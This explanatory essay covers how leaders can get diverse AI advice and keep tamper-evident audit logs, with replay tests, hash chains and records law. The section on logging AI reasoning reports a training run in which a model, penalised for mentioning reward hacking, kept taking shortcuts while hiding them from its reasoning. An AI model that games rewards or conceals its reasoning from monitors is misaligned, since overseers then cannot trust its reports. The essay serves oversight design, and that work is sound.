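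Switching providers is like changing audit firms, because it brings in a company with different interests. Upgrading to the same provider's next model doesn't do this, and is more like changing the audit partner within a firm. Given the weak evidence from auditing, a fixed limit of a few years seems harder to justify than a regular review by a different provider's model. The office could have that model examine the 50 most important recommendations of the past year, and replace the main advisor if the review goes badly.

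### Choosing the advisor that agrees

A leader with several advisors can pick the one that agrees with her. Suppose she has a bad plan, and each of her three advisors would wrongly endorse it 10% of the time. With one advisor, she has a 10% chance of getting an endorsement. With three independent advisors, the chance that at least one endorses it is

$$1-0.9^3=0.271$$

or 27%. If the three mostly share their errors, as in the earlier example, it is only 16%. Diversity therefore makes things worse for a leader who is shopping for approval, and the more independent the advisors are, the more it helps her to fool herself.

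The results reverse if she needs all three to agree. Independent advisors would then approve her bad plan only 0.1% of the time. But they would also hold up many good plans. If false objections are as common as false endorsements, at least one of the three would wrongly object 27% of the time. A reasonable rule is that an objection doesn't block the plan, but somebody has to answer it in writing. The office should also choose the advisors before anyone asks the question, and present all their answers together on one page. Rotation dates also need to be set in advance, or a leader can use rotation to get rid of an advisor that keeps disagreeing.

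### Secrets and speed

Each additional system is another place from which secrets can leak. As a hypothetical example, if each system has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, three independent systems have about a 5.9% chance of at least one. An office can reduce this risk by giving the full files to only one advisor and sending the others a version without names or classified details. A question such as "Should a country with these finances guarantee its second-largest bank?" can still get a useful answer. For questions that depend on the removed details, a second model on the government's own computers or a trusted person with clearance is a better choice.

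Disagreement also takes time. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, describes an experiment with 25 groups on a complex planning task. The experiment compared devil's advocacy with a method in which groups work through opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate made better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

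AI advisors can answer in parallel within minutes, so most of the delay comes from people reading and arguing. In a crisis, an office could ask two advisors once, allow no debate between them, and give the prime minister half a page on where they differ. If a bank is failing on a Sunday night and both recommend a guarantee but disagree about its size, she has one number to settle before the markets open. She should not take their agreement on the guarantee as proof that it is right. A ten-minute call with a central banker who has seen neither answer would test that better than a third model would.

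## Audit logs and official records of AI advice

An office can't review a year of AI advice unless somebody kept a record of it. An audit log records the questions an AI advisor received, the material it used, its answers, and the version of the advisor that gave them. The log is protected so that nobody can alter an entry later without leaving evidence.

A chat history contains less than an audit log. It lists the conversations a user sees in the app, and it tends to leave out the system prompt and the notes that the software selected. The user can usually delete it. A meeting minute is a person's summary of what people decided and why. It might read "The minister decided to cut road maintenance" without mentioning that an AI suggested the cut. Live monitoring checks conversations as they happen and can stop an answer before the leader reads it, whereas a log only helps people who review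 the conversations afterwards.

### What an entry needs

An entry should let a stranger reconstruct the consultation years later. Here is one for the transport minister who had to find 80 million:

| Part of the entry | Example | What a reviewer couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and date | "The finance ministry wants 4% off my budget. Where do I cut?" | Whether her wording favoured one answer |
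| Selected memory | "Does not want the rail upgrade delayed" | Why the answer never mentions a delay |
| System prompt | "Begin with a recommendation" | Whether someone had changed the instructions |
| Model version and filters | The dated release in use that day | Whether an update changed the advice |
| Sources | The four budget lines, as they stood that day | Whether the figures were wrong or incomplete |
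| Answer | Take 80 million from road maintenance | What she read |
| What she did | Cut roads by 80 million, having planned to spread the cut | Whether the advice changed anything |

The log has to store the text of the notes and documents, not just links, because the linked files may change later. Software can fill in every row except the last, where a private secretary has to add the decision and any provisional view the minister wrote down.

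The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that because prompts, training data and programming together determine a chatbot's answer, the public should be able to see all of them, just as it can learn which people helped to make a policy. A minister's office could release the prompts, but it normally doesn't have the training data, so the most it can do beyond that is record exactly which model it used.

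### How chained hashes expose tampering

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a chained log, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

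$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}\,\|\,e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the text of entry $n$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two texts. Suppose a deputy deletes an embarrassing warning from entry 40 of 200. The stored hash $h_{40}$ no longer matches the text. If he recalculates $h_{40}$ to match the altered text, $h_{41}$ no longer matches, and so on through entry 200.

A deputy with full access could recalculate all 161 hashes, which takes a computer less than a second. The chain can therefore expose his changes only if a copy of the hashes is kept where he can't alter it. If the office sends the newest hash to the national archive every evening, his rewritten chain won't match the archive's copy. The archive can't read the minister's questions from a hash, so sending it reveals almost nothing secret.

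Chaining doesn't detect a consultation that was never logged or an entry that was false when written. An office can partly check for missing entries by comparing the number of entries with the provider's bill.

### An invented year in the transport minister's log

Suppose the minister gets 50 recommendations a quarter, and the provider replaces the model on October 1.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
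|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed, out of 50 | 29 | 33 | 38 | 42 |
| Answers that objected to part of her plan, out of 50 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Budget answers that offered to delay the rail upgrade | 0 of 7 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 |

All 200 answers could look perfectly reasonable one at a time. Together they contain three things worth investigating.

The share of advice she followed rose from 58% to 84%, which is probably too much to be chance. The increase may still be harmless, because the advice could have improved or her questions could have become easier. The entries for her provisional views would help show whether it is.

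None of the 30 budget answers listed delaying the rail upgrade as an option. If a delay deserved a mention in even a tenth of them, the chance that all 30 would have omitted it is only about 4%. A reviewer has to think of an option before counting how often it appears, so it helps to first list the options in the ministry's own papers.

The AI advisor's objections nearly disappeared in the quarter when its version changed. The timing suggests that the update caused the drop, but the change also came in autumn, when ministries finish their budgets, and the minister may have been asking for help with plans she had already settled.

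### Replay tests

In a replay test, the tester resends an old question to the model after changing either its memory or its weights, and keeps everything else the same. The tester also reruns the question with nothing changed, for comparison.

The ministry could put the 30 budget questions to both versions, with and without the minister's notes, five times each. That makes 600 answers. Invented results might look like this:

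| Version | Memory | Offered to delay the upgrade | Objected to part of her plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | 0% | 7% |
| New | No | 41% | 9% |
| Old | Yes | 0% | 27% |
| Old | No | 44% | 30% |

Removing the notes brings the delay back in both versions, so her memory profile was suppressing it. The objections return only in the old version, so the update caused their decline. The office should therefore edit one note to restore the delay and complain to the provider about the decline in objections.

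The same method can screen an update before the office accepts it, but replaying past advice is possible only while the old version is still available. Providers retire models, so an office that rents its advisor should run these tests every few months rather than wait for an inquiry. Replays also can't show what the minister would have decided after reading a different answer.

### What a log can miss

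Influence can build up through messages that each look harmless. Oberman's formal result on gradual influence is a reason not to expect much from reading log entries one by one. The counts in the invented log are more useful than any single page of it, but they show only that reliance rose, and a person has to decide whether it rose too far.

The reviewer should not work for anyone the log might embarrass. The deputy who secretly added a line to the transport minister's system prompt, for example, should not review her log. At ten minutes an entry, reading her log for the whole year takes about 33 hours, which is feasible. Logs of that length for a 30-member cabinet would take 1,000 hours, so reviewers would have to read a sample or get help from a model made by a different company than the advisor's.

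Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a log can include it if the provider makes it available. This reasoning may not fully explain the advice, because it can leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. The run was not part of any production model.

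Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have caught about 89 in 100 shortcuts at the start and about 64 in 100 by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

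*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But a customer can't easily check whether a provider has unknowingly made the same mistake. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

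An office should log the AI's reasoning, because most of the shortcuts were still visible in it even at the end of the bad run. Reasoning that shows the AI ignored a document is valuable, but the office learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The logging rule in the European Union's AI Act normally wouldn't apply to an AI system that gives a minister or a board general advice on strategy or budgets. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) describes. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but advising a minister or a board is not on the list. A system meant for choosing which employees to dismiss would count as high-risk, even if only the chief executive used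 it.

The rule doesn't apply to anyone yet, either. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the listed uses, the rule will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

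Even then, the Act requires logs to be kept for only six months. If the invented log above were kept only that long, its first two quarters would be gone by the end of the year, along with most of the evidence that anything had changed. A European leader's office that wants a useful log will have to set one up voluntarily.

### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history

Freedom of information laws let people request information that public bodies hold. On January 14, 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received a request for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then its minister. The department's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that it withheld the history on February 11.

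The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, writing for *New Scientist*, then narrowed the request to queries that Kyle had entered "in an official capacity", and the department granted it. London Freelance Branch's *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?* infers that a chatbot conversation is now disclosable, like an email exchange with a person. *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) reports that *New Scientist* believed the request was the first test anywhere of disclosure laws on chatbot conversations.

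The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that ministers' search histories had stayed private because a search doesn't produce new information, whereas a chatbot writes an answer that didn't exist before. The difference between a search tool and an AI advisor is similar.

The case is a weaker precedent than it sounds. A department made the decision, not a court, so it doesn't bind other departments. Kyle's questions were also not sensitive. Besides asking about podcasts and slow adoption of AI, he had ChatGPT define "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion", according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. British law has exemptions for policy that is still being formed, so a department would have a much stronger case for withholding a minister's questions about next month's budget.

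Disclosure let the London Freelance Branch, part of the UK's journalists' union, raise the useful question of whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest, since he was asking ChatGPT how to spread the use of products like ChatGPT.

These laws cover only information that exists. When somebody asked the Scottish Government for transcripts of its special advisers' chats with AI, it replied that it held none, because the advisers had confirmed they don't use AI for government business (Scottish Government's *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation*). That may well be true, but the reply rested on the advisers' word. An official log would have let somebody check at least their use of official systems.

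### US federal records

Two American laws cover these records, one for federal agencies and one for the White House. For agencies, the main document is the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated August 21, 2026. Using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record, but the answer may become one if, for instance, an official relies on it in making a decision, shares it with colleagues or saves it in an agency system for official use.

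Suppose a cabinet secretary asks an AI advisor ten questions, acts on seven answers and ignores three. The seven she used are probably official records, at least if her office saved them, but the other three probably aren't, because the guidance excludes results that the agency never acts on. A later investigator would find only the seven answers and could not calculate that she followed 70% of the advice.

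Some of the seven might disappear too. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the advisor's answer became the first draft of a memo, the agency could keep the memo and destroy the draft, and nobody could then see how much of the memo the AI had written. Agencies may also destroy records that they need for less than 180 days and that have no legal or financial purpose.

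The guidance treats audit trails the same way. If an employee switches on logging just to jog her memory, the log is likely a personal file. An agency-wide log becomes a record if, for example, the security department captures part of it for an investigation. These rules are a sensible way to keep archives manageable, and an agency can keep more if it decides it has a business or legal need. But they work poorly for studying the AI's influence, which requires the rejected advice and the drafts.

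Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that when agencies fail to create records of their AI interactions, they effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

The Presidential Records Act, which covers the White House, is in dispute. In early April 2026 the Justice Department declared it unconstitutional. White House staff then had to preserve text messages only if they were the "sole record of official decision-making", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). On May 20 a federal court ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisors to comply with the Act in full. The order also forbids them from sending presidential records in disappearing messages without copying an official account, DRG News (2026) reports.

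KRDO reports that Judge John Bates thought the Act was likely constitutional but put no restrictions directly on the president or vice president. The government appealed, and in October the appeals judges strongly challenged the argument that presidential records are the president's private property (Hallas, 2026, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*).

The dispute now includes chatbots. *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) reports that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of President Trump's AI use. The outcome of the larger court case will probably determine whether anyone can make a president keep such conversations.

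### Companies and courts

Companies generally have to keep minutes of board meetings, but no general law in the United States or the EU requires a log of what a chief executive asks an AI advisor. If a log exists, opponents in a lawsuit can often demand the relevant parts. American federal courts expect a company to preserve relevant electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and can penalise it for losing them.

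A cautious company lawyer has a reason to advise against logging at all, because a log showing that directors approved advice without reading it would help their opponents in a lawsuit. But directors sometimes need to prove that they considered a decision properly, and a log showing that the board asked for alternatives and challenged the answer would help them do that.

Leaving record retention to the AI provider does not reliably prevent disclosure. In 2025 the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, even though the users were not parties to the lawsuit.

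### Will leaders stop asking?

The main objection to logging is that it discourages candid questions. A minister who doesn't know what "quantum" means ought to ask somebody, and an AI advisor is a good choice because she can ask it without embarrassment. After seeing Kyle's questions in the press, she may decide not to ask. Or she may use a private account on her own phone, where the AI would influence her just as much, but with no official record and worse security.

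The second possibility is more worrying, and something similar may already happen with messages. In January 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight wrote to the White House after Trump posted screenshots suggesting that he used a disappearing-message app with foreign leaders (*Demanding Answers on Trump's Apparent Use of Auto-Deleting, Signal-Like Messaging App*, 2026). The letter asked the White House to confirm that it was preserving the messages, so it is evidence only that the group suspected a breach. Nobody seems to have measured whether leaders ask an AI advisor different questions when they know the conversation is logged.

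The objection is stronger against publishing logs than against keeping them. Kyle's embarrassment came from newspaper coverage, and a log that no journalist could read for twenty years would not have caused it. Leaders already speak in front of note-takers and send emails that are archived. They do have reason to fear that an AI log, unlike the minutes of a meeting, would include private doubts they shared late at night.

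An official advisor can draw on the ministry's files and a memory of why the cabinet rejected a plan, which a chatbot on the minister's phone lacks. If the official system is good, the minister has less reason to use a private account. An office could also adopt the rule in the May court order and require a copy of any official exchange on a private account. This would help when ministers forget to keep records, but it wouldn't stop a minister who is determined to avoid them.

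### Sealed logs, delayed release and cleared auditors

An office can keep a complete log and still restrict who reads it. There are three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who reads the log | Effect on frank questions | When somebody would find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | Nobody, unless a court or inquiry opens it | Small, if leaders trust the seal | After the harm is serious enough for an inquiry |
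| Delayed release | Anyone, after perhaps 20 years | Small for most questions | Long after the leader has left office |
| Cleared auditor | One or a few vetted people, every few months | Depends on who appoints them | Within months |

A sealed log deters deliberate tampering, because anyone who plants an instruction knows the record of it will still be there if there is an inquiry. It doesn't help with slow changes that nobody suspects. Releasing the log after a delay helps historians and might make a leader slightly more careful about her reputation, but it can't correct advice she is still following.

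Only the auditor could catch the transport minister's missing option while the rail upgrade was still undecided. The auditor is also the largest risk to secrecy, since one indiscreet person could end a career. But much of the audit doesn't require reading the minister's private questions. Software can count the recommendations, version changes and objections, and the auditor can then open only the entries behind an unusual count. For the 30 budget answers, the auditor would read only the entries about the budget.

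The office could combine these arrangements by sealing the full log, letting an auditor inspect samples every quarter, publishing a few totals each year and releasing the rest after 20 years. If it chains the hash of each entry instead of the full text, it can also delete a purely personal conversation without breaking the chain, though someone other than the minister should agree that it was personal.

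The minister should not be able to choose or dismiss the auditor. Parliament or a court could appoint the auditor for a government, and a committee of independent directors could do it for a company.
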